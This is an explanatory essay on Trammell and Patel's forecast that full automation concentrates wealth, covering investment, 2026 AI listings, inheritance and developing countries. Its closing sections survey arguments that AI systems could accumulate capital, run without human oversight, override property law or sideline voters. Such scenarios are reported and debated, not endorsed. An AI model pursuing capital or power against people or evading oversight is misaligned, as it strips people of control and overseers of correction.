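Ten thousand people with $100,000 each could pool their money and pay for the research together. Trammell and Patel point out that if larger pools earn more, people should want to hand all their capital to a few managers in return for a proportional share of the profits. Presumably they don't because pooling has drawbacks. The advantage of the rich therefore depends on how hard it is to pool small savings, and banks and index funds already make that easier.

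Trammell and Patel expect AIs to make investment decisions eventually, so anyone with the same budget for advice would get equally good advice, though a larger fortune could still buy more advice. A trading firm with private knowledge might do better than others for a while, but they expect this advantage to fade as the world changes. They compare such a firm to the Knights Templar, who were great investors in the Middle Ages but would not do especially well if someone dropped them into the future.

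The rich can also invest in young private companies. Much of each year's economic growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. Economists call these firms "Luttmer rockets". They are usually private while growing fastest, so most of the gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. Ordinary investors get some of the gains indirectly, because listed companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

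Founders' fortunes make each generation more unequal, but they also stop the richest investors of the past from collecting all the new wealth. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end when AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because people who are already rich could own those systems and pass them on.

But size can also be a disadvantage. An investor with $1 trillion who bought a thousand startups outright for $10 million each would have invested only 1 percent of the money. Small, fast-growing firms can therefore make a moderately rich person much richer while adding little to the largest fortunes.

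### Why companies stay private

A growing share of corporate wealth is in private companies, which ordinary investors cannot buy into. Trammell and Patel call this the privatization of returns. They report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

Trammell and Patel cite research that attributes this mainly to intangible assets, such as secret technology, which are hard for outsiders to value. Suppose half of all startups are worth $100 million and half $20 million, and only investors who pay experts to inspect the technology can tell which is which. The public would offer the average, $60 million. The owners of a good startup would refuse, because a large investor who had inspected it might pay $90 million. Only the weak startups would accept, so the public would learn to offer $20 million. A good startup could prove its value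 by publishing its technology, but then its rivals could copy it.

Trammell and Patel expect intangible assets to become more important as technology advances, which would keep more companies private. They also think concentrated wealth could reinforce this trend. Companies accept the costs of going public because many more people can then buy their shares. If a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else would have too little money to make a listing worthwhile.

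The rise from 8 to 19 percent is evidence that access has narrowed, but it has limits. The figures come from Federal Reserve data on closely held companies outside finance, which include ordinary family businesses as well as AI startups. They measure the value of private companies, not whether those companies earn investors higher returns. The comparison also begins at the height of the dot-com boom, when listed technology companies were unusually expensive, so a different starting year might show a smaller rise. Companies whose shares anyone can buy still account for 81 percent of corporate capital.

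AI could reverse the trend, partly by making intangible assets easier to value. Trammell and Patel describe a race between better financial technology and the forces keeping companies private, and they think the gap in returns is unlikely to close completely.

### How much risk to take

People with the same savings and the same investments to choose from can still end up with very different fortunes because they take different amounts of risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means making a fortune grow as fast as possible over the long run.

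Consider a bet that wins 60 percent of the time and pays as much as the gambler stakes. Over ten typical rounds, the gambler wins six and loses four. Someone who stakes 20 percent of their money each time turns $100 into

$100 × 1.2^6 × 0.8^4 = $122

and someone who stakes 50 percent turns it into

$100 × 1.5^6 × 0.5^4 = $71

The bet is equally favorable to both, but recovering from a 50 percent loss takes a 100 percent gain. For an even-money bet, the Kelly rule is to stake a share of wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 20 percent.

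| Share staked each round | Typical growth per round | $100 after 100 typical rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 percent | $450 |
| 20 percent | 2.0 percent | $749 |
| 50 percent | −3.3 percent | $3 |

The gambler who stakes half typically loses almost everything. The average result after 100 rounds is still about $1.4 million, because a few extremely lucky runs produce enormous fortunes.

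Trammell and Patel apply this to the whole economy. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, and at least some people invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends. Over time, the probability that those people own at least 99.9 percent of the world's wealth, or any other share short of all of it, approaches one, because luck evens out while their higher growth rate keeps compounding.

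Kelly investors may take a very long time to outgrow the rest. After 100 rounds, nearly one in five gamblers who stake half would still be richer than a typical Kelly investor, though fewer than one in a thousand would be after 1,000 rounds. Excessive caution slows growth less than excessive risk does, so cautious investors fall behind slowly. If Kelly investors started with 1 percent of the wealth and everyone else staked 10 percent, they would typically need about 900 rounds to own half.

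The rule also does not show how much risk a person should take. A family that would suffer badly from losing a fifth of its savings has good reason to risk less, even if that leaves its descendants with a smaller share of the world's wealth.

In Trammell and Patel's account, the eventual owners must therefore do more than start out rich and save patiently. They must also invest much like Kelly investors, and commit themselves and their heirs to continue. Trammell and Patel reject the view that people with the most children will end up owning most of the wealth. They advise anyone who wants to become one of the eventual owners to start saving early, get into private AI companies, and take unusually large risks. They admit that such a person will "probably go bust", but see no other way to catch up. They advise someone who is already among the richest to avoid such gambles and follow the Kelly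 rule precisely.

### Whether ordinary people can invest in AI

By June 2026, Trammell was less worried about access than he and Patel had been in the essay. He told Patel that it is "already not that hard" to index, or buy a small part of every company through a fund. He said that, excluding tiny companies, well under 20 percent of the value of American companies is private. He expected the leading AI companies to list before long, and AI to make the paperwork for public companies easier. He guessed that indexing would keep getting easier in the long run, despite the recent rise in private ownership.

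Patel was more worried. He said a small fraction of the companies of a century ago produced most of the value created since, so families that didn't invest in them fell behind. Index funds solved that problem, but he suggested they may have done so only for a "brief golden window" that closed about five years ago, when private companies began to take more of the gains.

His history also suggests that easy indexing has a drawback for equality, because it lets rich heirs, not just ordinary savers, keep up with the market. Patel said the Rockefellers might be trillionaires today if their fortune had grown with the economy. If AI makes indexing easier still, it could protect old fortunes from the bad investments that used to shrink them.

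Whether ordinary people need shares in AI companies depends on who profits from AI. In the same interview, Imas contrasted electricity, which mostly benefited the people and businesses that used it, with social media, where much of the profit went to the companies that ran it. Imas thinks AI could be like electricity if open models, which anyone can download and run, stay six to nine months behind the best private ones. Every large company would then use AI, and a fund that owned all of them would share in the gains.

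Trammell and Patel note that railroad owners received only a small share of the growth that railroads made possible, and most went to people buying and selling the goods that trains carried. But AI may be different if the best model can improve itself or learn from its work, because the company that owns it could then extend its lead over competitors. Patel also pointed out that a few technology companies already make up a growing share of the main American stock index.

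Patel hoped that AI models would become cheap and interchangeable, so that no company could keep most of the gains. Trammell warned that this would create fierce competition and leave companies less room to slow down for safety. He suggested that one company could keep a large lead while many people owned its shares, so that the profits would be widely shared even without many competing companies.

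### What the AI companies have done since

To show that ordinary people were being shut out, Trammell and Patel wrote that they could not buy xAI directly through a 401(k), the usual American retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could. The example was out of date within about six months. According to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026), xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 7 July. Many 401(k) accounts hold funds that follow the index and must buy the shares in it.

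Anthropic followed in November, selling shares at $83 each that began trading on the 19th. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the company will join the index on 21 December. Newly listed companies used to wait months to join, but Nasdaq now requires only 15 trading days.

Large investors paid the same price as the public in Anthropic's stock offering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that Anthropic raised about $81 billion from the public sale and another $26 billion from a private sale at the same price, with Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the public offering for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

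These sales weaken the claim that AI companies will stay private because their technology is hard to value. AI companies also need so much physical equipment that even very rich private investors may not want to pay for all of it. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars has a strong reason to sell shares to the public.

But by the time the public could buy shares in Anthropic, it was already worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, as implied by the market value MarketWatch reports. Someone who invested in a company when it was worth $10 billion would have made roughly a hundred times their money by the time it reached that value, ignoring the effect of new shares. For public buyers to do as well, Anthropic would have to be worth about $110 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Most of the growth in dollars may still lie ahead, but the growth that could multiply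 an early investment a hundredfold happened while the company was private. The next generation of startups could follow the same pattern.

Ordinary savers also get only small amounts through index funds. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion, and market estimates suggest they will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Someone with $10,000 in such a fund would own about $75 of Anthropic's shares.

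Savers whose funds follow the S&P 500 will have to wait longer to own newly listed companies. Veiga (2026), in *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*, reports that the index still requires a company to have traded for at least 12 months and to have made a profit over the past year. The trading requirement keeps SpaceX out until at least June 2027, and the company lost $4.9 billion in 2025. The wait also protects savers from buying during the initial excitement. SpaceX's shares rose about 50 percent in their first three days, then lost nearly all of that gain within days. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week, then rose nearly 50 percent from their low.

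OpenAI is still private. In June it filed confidentially for a listing but said it had not decided on the timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026, citing the work needed on safety (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

OpenAI's listing is now expected in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than expected. A company can therefore become worth over a trillion dollars before the public can buy its shares directly. The shortfall also suggests that private money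 has limits, which supports Trammell's expectation that such companies will eventually list.

### Access and ownership

The listings have so far supported the view Trammell took in June more than the essay's warning about access. But access affects only the return people earn on their savings. Even if everyone could buy every company on equal terms, inequality would still settle at a high level, because the richest tenth of American households already own 93 percent of the stock households hold.

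A stock market listing can also add to the largest fortunes. SpaceX's listing made Elon Musk the first trillionaire. When the company joined the Nasdaq-100 and its shares fell, Musk still had $973 billion, according to ABC News, while the second-richest person, Larry Page, had $303 billion.

For people who have savings, even a small investment could be worth a lot in absolute terms. Trammell told Patel that in an economy productive enough to automate much of the work, either returns would be high or machine-made goods would rapidly become cheaper. At a return of 30 percent a year, all of it reinvested, $10,000 becomes about $138,000 in ten years. A billionaire who did the same would have $13.8 billion and would still be 100,000 times as rich.

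People with no savings would have to buy capital out of their wages. Even high wages would buy only a tiny fraction of all capital once labor's share of income had become tiny.

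## Inheritance, charitable trusts and poor countries

Most people start adult life with labor to sell and little capital, and poor countries are in much the same position. Both have been able to catch up because labor becomes more valuable as capital accumulates, whoever owns the capital. A young worker earns more because she uses equipment that belongs to older people, and she saves part of her wages for retirement. A poor country imports machines and methods from richer ones, and its wages rise. Trammell and Patel call the two processes closely analogous and expect full automation to weaken or end both, because the owners of capital would no longer need the labor of young people and poor countries.

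### When the young cannot earn their way up

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, modeled a milder version of this problem. Each person in their model lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work, spend half their wages, and put the rest into machines and into skills of their own. In old age they live on what the machines and skills earn, and they leave nothing to their children. Output is

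Q = 10 × (L + u × M)^0.6 × S^0.4

where L is the labor of the young, M is the number of machines, S is the skill of the old, and u is the number of young workers one machine can replace. (Their text implies 0.5 for both exponents, but their results match 0.6 and 0.4.) Machines therefore compete with the young and help the old. Sachs and Kotlikoff then raise u from 1 to 10 without warning.

| | Before | When machines improve | Two generations later |
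|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those now young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

Output almost triples at first, and the old collect the gains because they own the machines and the skills. But young people's wages halve, so they save half as much. The next generation starts with fewer machines and skills, which lowers wages again. Output settles 25 percent above its old level, but people have so little to spend in youth that they are as badly off as if their consumption had fallen by a fifth throughout their lives.

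In the same model, a government could prevent this by taking a little over a fifth of the machines from the old when the windfall arrives and paying the young what those machines earn beyond their replacement cost. Every generation is then better off than before the machines improved. The damage also depends on the size of the improvement. In some versions of a later model, in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), small advances in robotics hurt future generations while large ones help them.

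Neither result is a forecast for full automation. In the 2012 model, old people still have skills that machines cannot replace, and the stock of machines shrinks only because nobody leaves a bequest. In Trammell and Patel's future, rich owners keep reinvesting, so capital grows and wages might rise too. But anyone who started with only labor would still keep falling further behind those who started with capital.

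### What parents leave

If wages no longer let children catch up, their place in the distribution will depend on how much wealth their parents have per child and what share of it they pass on. A couple with $10 million who pass on 80 percent to two children leave each $4 million, while a couple with the same fortune who pass on 40 percent to four children leave each $1 million. Parents today also pass on knowledge, culture and genes that help their children earn more, but Trammell and Patel expect these to matter much less.

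If people lived to 120, had children at 30 and left everything at death, each heir would inherit at 90. Trammell and Patel think a person could then be orders of magnitude richer in her last two or three decades than in the rest of her life. They suggest that parents may avoid this by handing over more of their wealth long before they die.

After full automation, heirs who spent their inheritance would find it very hard to rebuild. Suppose two sisters inherit $10 million each and one spends $9 million of it. Today, the spender's children could still earn as much as their cousins. After full automation, their cousins would stay ten times as rich if both branches of the family reinvested the same share of their income. Trammell and Patel think such a loss would be essentially impossible to recover from, which is too strong for someone who keeps a tenth of the money. She could catch up in about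 58 years if her wealth grew four percentage points a year faster than her sister's. But she could not do that if her sister already reinvested nearly everything, and someone who had spent the whole fortune would have only wages to rebuild it from.

### Trusts, foundations and the 5 percent rule

Rich families would therefore have a strong reason to stop their heirs from spending. They could use a family trust, which holds wealth for descendants but doesn't let them spend it quickly. An older device, the fee tail, kept land in one line of descent until most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. Trammell and Patel note that complex trusts have become somewhat easier to set up, and that AI agents may be easier than people to bind to a fixed policy. An AI trustee could keep reinvesting long after the founder's death.

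Charitable foundations could grow in the same way if they spent slowly. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. How much that restrains them depends on the return they earn:

| Return on assets | Share of income the foundation must spend | Growth if it spends only the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | All of it | None |
| 10 percent | One half | 5 percent a year |
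| 30 percent | One sixth | 25 percent a year |
| 100 percent | One twentieth | 95 percent a year |

Trammell and Patel say the 5 percent minimum would be "close to meaningless" if returns were many times higher, and that foundations can largely get around it anyway. At such returns, the minimum would hardly slow a foundation's growth in dollars, but it could still affect its share of all wealth. With a 30 percent return, a foundation that spent 5 percent of its assets would grow faster than anyone who spent more than a sixth of their income. A family trust that spent only 1 percent of its assets would grow faster still, doubling in size relative to the foundation about every 22 years.

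Mowshowitz doubts that inheritance would matter much. He expects a world with such advanced AI to have solved aging and disease, so the very rich would rarely die and there would be few estates to pass on or tax. The essay itself mentions that ancestors might never die. If Mowshowitz is right, Trammell and Patel's account of inheritance mostly fails, but their conclusion about inequality gets stronger, because the original owners could keep compounding their wealth without trusts and their children would depend entirely on gifts. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the essay treats charitable trusts as future owners of capital but not the AIs that would presumably run them.

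### How poor countries have caught up

Trammell and Patel write that the world's poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Rich countries have to invent new technology to grow, while poor ones can import existing technology and use it to make their workers more productive.

Poor countries have apparently found it easier to buy machines than to learn to use them well. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) tracked how countries moved between four groups over five-year periods. On average, a country took 16 years to leave the lowest group for capital but 44 years to leave the lowest group for productivity, meaning how much it produces from its capital and labor.

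AI that could run a factory by itself might remove that obstacle, and foreign investors could then build productive factories almost anywhere. But most of the income would go to the investors. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly proportional to the capital their people own at the start. Suppose people in one country own $200,000 of capital each and people in another own $10,000. At a 20 percent return, their incomes from capital are $40,000 and $2,000. If both countries reinvest half, both incomes grow 10 percent a year and the ratio stays at 20 to 1. Poor countries could therefore keep growing even if they stopped catching up. In this example, the poorer country reaches the richer one's original income in about 31 years.

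### How automation abroad can lower a poor country's income

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how automation could leave a poor country worse off even in absolute terms. In one of their models, the poor country owns no capital and exports simple goods made by hand, which richer countries combine with their own capital. World output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which capital's share of income equals its weight in production. Automation raises that weight, which increases output but leaves labor a smaller share of it.

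Suppose there are two units of capital per worker and capital's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 7 percent, but wages fall by 11 percent, and so does the income of a country that has only labor to sell. With enough capital per worker, the gain in output would outweigh the fall in labor's share, and wages would rise.

Over time, the higher return on capital encourages people to accumulate more of it, which raises wages. If capital and labor are the only inputs and the long-run return stays the same, workers end up better off. But Korinek and Stiglitz show that wages can stay lower permanently if land or other natural resources are scarce. They conclude that convergence between countries "would then be arrested, perhaps even reversed". Trammell and Patel cite them to support the firmer claim that the force behind catch-up growth will end once capital can easily replace labor.

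A government can tax the winners from automation only if they live in the same country as the losers. Automation also threatens the most successful route out of poverty of the past half-century, which is to export manufactured goods made with cheap labor and then move on to more complex products. South Korea, which rejected advice to specialize in growing rice, took this route, as did other East Asian countries. If robots in rich countries can make the simple goods more cheaply, countries that haven't yet industrialized may never be able to start. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which rich economies bypass much of the Global South because they need neither its workers nor its markets.

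Oil or minerals would protect only a few countries. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the workers. But natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of the world's income, so poor countries would receive only a small share of that income even if they owned all the resources. They don't own all of them. Piketty found that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI could reduce demand for some resources, and that oil exporters might lose while countries that sell rare earth metals gain.

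### What the research of 2026 suggests

Recent studies mostly concern AI that works alongside people, so they can't show what full automation would do. The most hopeful is the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones. The share of jobs that could become much more productive is similar in both groups. The World Bank thinks AI could help poor countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided they improve their electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity.

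Poor countries may get little protection from having fewer jobs at risk of automation at home. A garment worker can lose her job because a factory in another country automates, even if her own factory does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that cheap automation could give rich countries less reason to send service work abroad. According to the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which covers 122 countries, AI and other automation affect fewer tasks in poor countries but are more likely to replace the worker when they do.

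So far, rich countries seem to be gaining more. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2026) compares industries' growth between 2022 and 2023 and concludes that generative AI will probably widen income gaps in the near term. One year at the start of the technology's spread is weak evidence, but usage data also support this conclusion. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that India used Claude about a quarter as much as would be expected from its working-age population, and Nigeria a fifth as much.

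Imam and Temple calculated what would happen under different patterns of AI adoption. If AI made countries at every level more productive, the average time to leave the lowest productivity group would fall from 44 to 29 years. If it mainly helped countries that already had strong skills, the time would rise to 59 years. They chose the size of these effects for illustration, so the figures are not forecasts.

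In the June interview with Patel, Imas described how the better outcome might come about. Mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany, because Nigerians skipped a stage of banking that Germans had already built. Open models could let poor countries skip stages in the same way. *AI meets trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that countries that are slow to adopt AI can also gain from cheaper imports, although they need to use AI themselves to stay competitive. But even with a free model, a country would have to buy the chips, power plants and robots for an automated economy, or let foreigners own them.

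### Advice to developing countries

Patel asked what India or Nigeria should do if they make neither AI models nor the hardware for them. Trammell first recommended that they start buying shares in the companies that stand to gain, because AI could transform the economy quickly and poor countries own so little of it now. A government could do this through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests for the whole country, or subsidize its citizens to buy shares. He also recommended training workers to use AI, in case full automation takes a long time. Patel was less hopeful about training, since weak schools are one reason some countries are poor.

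If a government invested $100 per citizen at the end of each year for ten years, each citizen's stake would reach about $4,300 at a 30 percent return, but only about $1,260 at 5 percent. The fund could greatly improve poor people's lives, but like small savings in rich countries, it would not close the gap.

Its cost would also be highest where people need it most, because the same $100 could pay for electricity or schools. Fortune (2026) lists Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among the countries planning AI-focused funds, and all four can afford to wait for returns. A broad index would help much less if, as Imas warned, a few private companies kept most of the profits. Poor countries would also be relying on foreign governments to keep honoring their shares, even after those governments no longer needed poor countries' workers or trade.

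## Whether people would keep the capital and control the state

A poor country that lived on income from foreign shares would depend on governments that no longer needed anything from it. After full automation, the rich would be in much the same position. People can live on income from robots only while the law recognizes them as the robots' owners and someone with power enforces the law.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts Trammell and Patel's deduction and attacks what it assumes. Some of the assumptions are explicit: machines replace all labor, large fortunes earn high returns and pass to descendants in a stable world, and governments redistribute little. Mowshowitz adds four that he considers implicit:

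- People survive and can thrive.
- People remain the main owners of capital.
- People stay in control of their decisions and invest more or less sensibly, even though machines outthink them.
- Private property claims hold forever, however much one person owns.

When he discusses taxes, he adds the condition that a working human government can collect them. He does not expect these conditions to hold. Even if researchers solved every technical problem, including how to make AIs do what people want, he sees no path to the world Trammell and Patel describe. In the rest of his post, he accepts their premises only for the sake of argument.

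Trammell and Patel discuss whether people could keep control of the state, but they say much less about whether people would keep the capital.

### How AI systems could come to own the capital

In a comment under the essay, Kulveit praised its economics but wrote that he had "close to zero trust" in its conclusions as a picture of the future. One reason is that he expects AIs, not the descendants of today's rich, to end up with almost all capital.

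For this he relies on Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Millidge, an AI researcher, generously assumes that the change is slow and peaceful and that people own all the capital at the start. He compares these owners to the landed aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and they could have supplied the huge investments that factories and railways needed. Yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence.

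Millidge explains that capital shifted from land to factories. Factories earned more than land and could expand faster, so industrialists who started with a small loan overtook the old families. Most of the growth came from new firms, so an investor who spread money across established firms, as an index fund does, would have missed it.

Landowners also stopped knowing what their property was worth to other people. Suppose a field earns a tenant farmer $1,000 a year beyond living costs. A landlord who understands farming can charge nearly all of that. Now suppose a manufacturer could earn $20,000 a year on the same field. If the landlord knows nothing about factories and asks for $2,000, the manufacturer keeps $18,000 to invest. Millidge expects AIs to have the same advantage over human investors.

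Such leaks compound, so if the human share of all capital shrank by 1 percent in each round of growth, it would halve after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers usually capture more than half of the new value. If the human share halved in each round, it would fall below 1 percent after seven. People could still become very rich. If the economy grew tenfold in each of those seven rounds, human wealth would grow fivefold each time, for a total of about 78,000-fold.

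One reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. That is compatible with Millidge's argument, which is about their share of the economy. Another reader made a better objection, that people would keep most of the capital if they had AIs that were both loyal and competitive. It would be as if aristocrats had owned 90 percent of the capital, and 90 percent of industrialists and workers had worked to make them richer. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AIs with long-term aims of their own, but he expects some to appear anyway through mistakes, malice or a gradual loosening of human oversight.

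The law currently favors human owners. It generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, which cannot own or transfer anything, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026). But a state could give them legal personality, as states already do for companies, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) suggests that other states would probably recognize that status.

People could also lose control without any change in the law. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes how automated systems with payment tools and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out by itself) could run indefinitely without human oversight. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the line between managing someone else's property and owning property can "dissolve quickly in practice".

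*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests how control of capital could start to pass from people to AIs. If an AI runs a company for a human owner, the owner might do better by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. Owners who refused might then fall behind those who agreed.

Mowshowitz thinks AIs would end up with all the capital if the law let them own any, because they would get the best returns. But people could match those returns by hiring equally good AIs to invest for them. Trammell and Patel's account of saving still leads to Mowshowitz's conclusion. They argue that the most patient savers eventually own almost everything, and an AI with no family to support or leisure to pay for could be more patient than any person. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all capital and reinvest all their income, while people reinvest 90 percent. At a return of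 50 percent a year, AIs own half of all capital after about 136 years. At a return of 10 percent, it takes about 503 years.

If AIs can own capital and want to accumulate it, the claim that approximately everything will belong to the richest people and their heirs is wrong. Labor's share would still fall, because Trammell and Patel count an AI's earnings as income from capital. What people still owned could also remain very unequally divided.

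Whether people would be comfortable depends on prices. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish relative disempowerment, where people have plenty but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Someone whose income rose tenfold while food and energy prices rose fiftyfold would be poorer, even if virtual entertainment cost almost nothing.

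### Whether the law of property would survive

AIs would not need to earn the capital if they could take it. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, compares relying on human property law against superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and showing it to the sea. Habryka adds that property has not held up reliably through past changes of this size. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with such abilities still obeying people and the property law of 2025, and thinks AI beyond human control is more realistic.

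Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that anyone who assumes stable property is also making assumptions about who holds power. A property right is often just a row in a database that a state or a company runs. It has practical force only while the state can monitor what people do, can enforce its decisions, and is willing to act.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the best reason to think property might last. He argues that the strong often leave the property of the weak alone because taking it would make everyone's property less safe. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth that the federal government doesn't own, and the other 49 American states could outvote it or defeat it in a war. Assadi thinks they don't take that wealth mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He points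 to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, seized crops and wrecked an economy that war had already damaged.

The Russian case is only a partial guide, because the Bolsheviks lost the work of the people they robbed, whereas after full automation human work would no longer be needed. Assadi's argument therefore depends on the precedent that robbing people would set, since other AIs might later rob an AI that had helped. That risk would deter an AI only if it had something to lose, so Assadi would give AIs the right to earn wages and own property.

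Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* also proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that today's law gives people and AIs a reason to disempower each other first, and that these rights would let both gain from many small trades instead. Assadi's argument is more relevant here because, as he notes, theirs depends on AIs wanting to buy human labor and his does not. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan describes the world Assadi has in mind as one where, around 2100, AIs do basically all the work and people live on the proceeds of land or companies they own. Trammell and Patel imagine something very similar.

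Assadi says his reasoning would fail if a single AI became so powerful that it needed nobody else. He thinks this would take runaway improvement in AI software, which depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If that number is above one, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below one, progress fizzles out. At the start of 2026, he put the chance of runaway improvement at 5 to 10 percent, partly because the supply of chips could not grow quickly enough to help. His reasoning would also fail if AIs coordinated so well that they had no use for property law, or if they agreed on a rule that protected only AIs.

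Mowshowitz expects something like the last of these. He notes that societies have often taken the wealth of rich groups with little power while respecting everyone else's property. Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against people if many kinds of AI already worked alongside people in the same organizations. Amazon is far better organized than a beach ice cream seller, but it does not take the seller's ice cream. His historical examples suggest that conquerors take the most when a much stronger society suddenly meets a weaker one and the two share no law, as in colonial Tasmania. But in India, some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule.

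A slow, mixed transition would therefore help but might not be enough. After full automation, people would stand out as the only owners who could not run what they owned. A law that took property from such owners would hardly threaten a working AI, so it might not set the precedent that Assadi expects AIs to fear.

Assadi's proposal would protect people's property, but it would do so by giving AIs a lawful way to become richer than people. He hopes that companies would train AIs to choose to repay the cost of training and running them. But an AI that cost $1 million and earned $10 million could repay its makers and keep $9 million. As Mowshowitz points out, AIs could end up with all the capital even if everyone respected human property.

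Trammell and Patel's argument is affected differently depending on who overrides property rights. If AIs seized the capital, the prediction about its owners would be wrong. But Thompson also says that abundance might change how people understand property, which is the kind of change Trammell and Patel want. Mowshowitz calls heavy taxation of wealth the "nice" case of not respecting property. If voters chose such taxation, they would prevent the outcome Trammell and Patel predict but would not refute the prediction, which is about what happens without it.

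One reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that extreme inequality alone could cause property law to collapse, because people with no stake in the law stop supporting it. Such a collapse would be another of the shocks that Piketty thinks reset inequality. Trammell and Patel's argument requires AI to make society stable enough to prevent these shocks.

Ownership of galaxies is much harder to defend, and Mowshowitz asks in what sense anyone would own one. An order sent from Earth to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to arrive, and the owner would wait another 2.5 million years to learn whether anyone had obeyed. But the reasoning about shares of wealth applies equally well to a single planet.

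### Whether voters would keep control of the state

People could still legally own their property but lose control of the government that enforces their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens largely because states needed them. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders.

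Automation could remove each of these reasons. A strike would seriously hurt a government that raises $60 of every $100 from taxes on wages, but would barely affect one that raises $1 from wages and the rest from automated companies. If machines also did the policing, protesters could not hope that officers would change sides.

Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which get their money from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens, and tend to depend less on their citizens' consent. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that a democracy must decay once it has another source of money. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and nobody has yet observed a state that does not need its citizens at all.

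Elections might well continue, and *How to Count AIs* expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these powers would mean less and less as politicians relied on AIs to draft, interpret and carry out laws. This could happen without any AI rebelling. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labor gives society less reason to care about people and makes those already in power more effective. The people who control the AIs might sideline everyone else.

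*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. This doubt is reasonable, but Trammell and Patel cannot make much use of it because they also assume that full automation will arrive sooner or later.

Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the rich may bend policy in their favor, and that a robot army could put down a revolution without needing popular support. They also describe the theory that democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize. If so, democracy might disappear along with that power. Some people would respond by steering technology so that labor always stays necessary. Trammell and Patel call this hopeless, because rising wages would eventually make it profitable to build machines that replace people entirely.

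Trammell and Patel themselves answer that power can come from being able to disrupt things as well as from being needed, so people whom nobody needs may still be able to make others bargain with them. They think that with some imagination a society could spread this kind of power widely enough to give everyone a say, without letting anyone "bring the world to its knees". They compare democracy to physical fitness, which was a by-product of work until the physical work ended and people had to start exercising on purpose.

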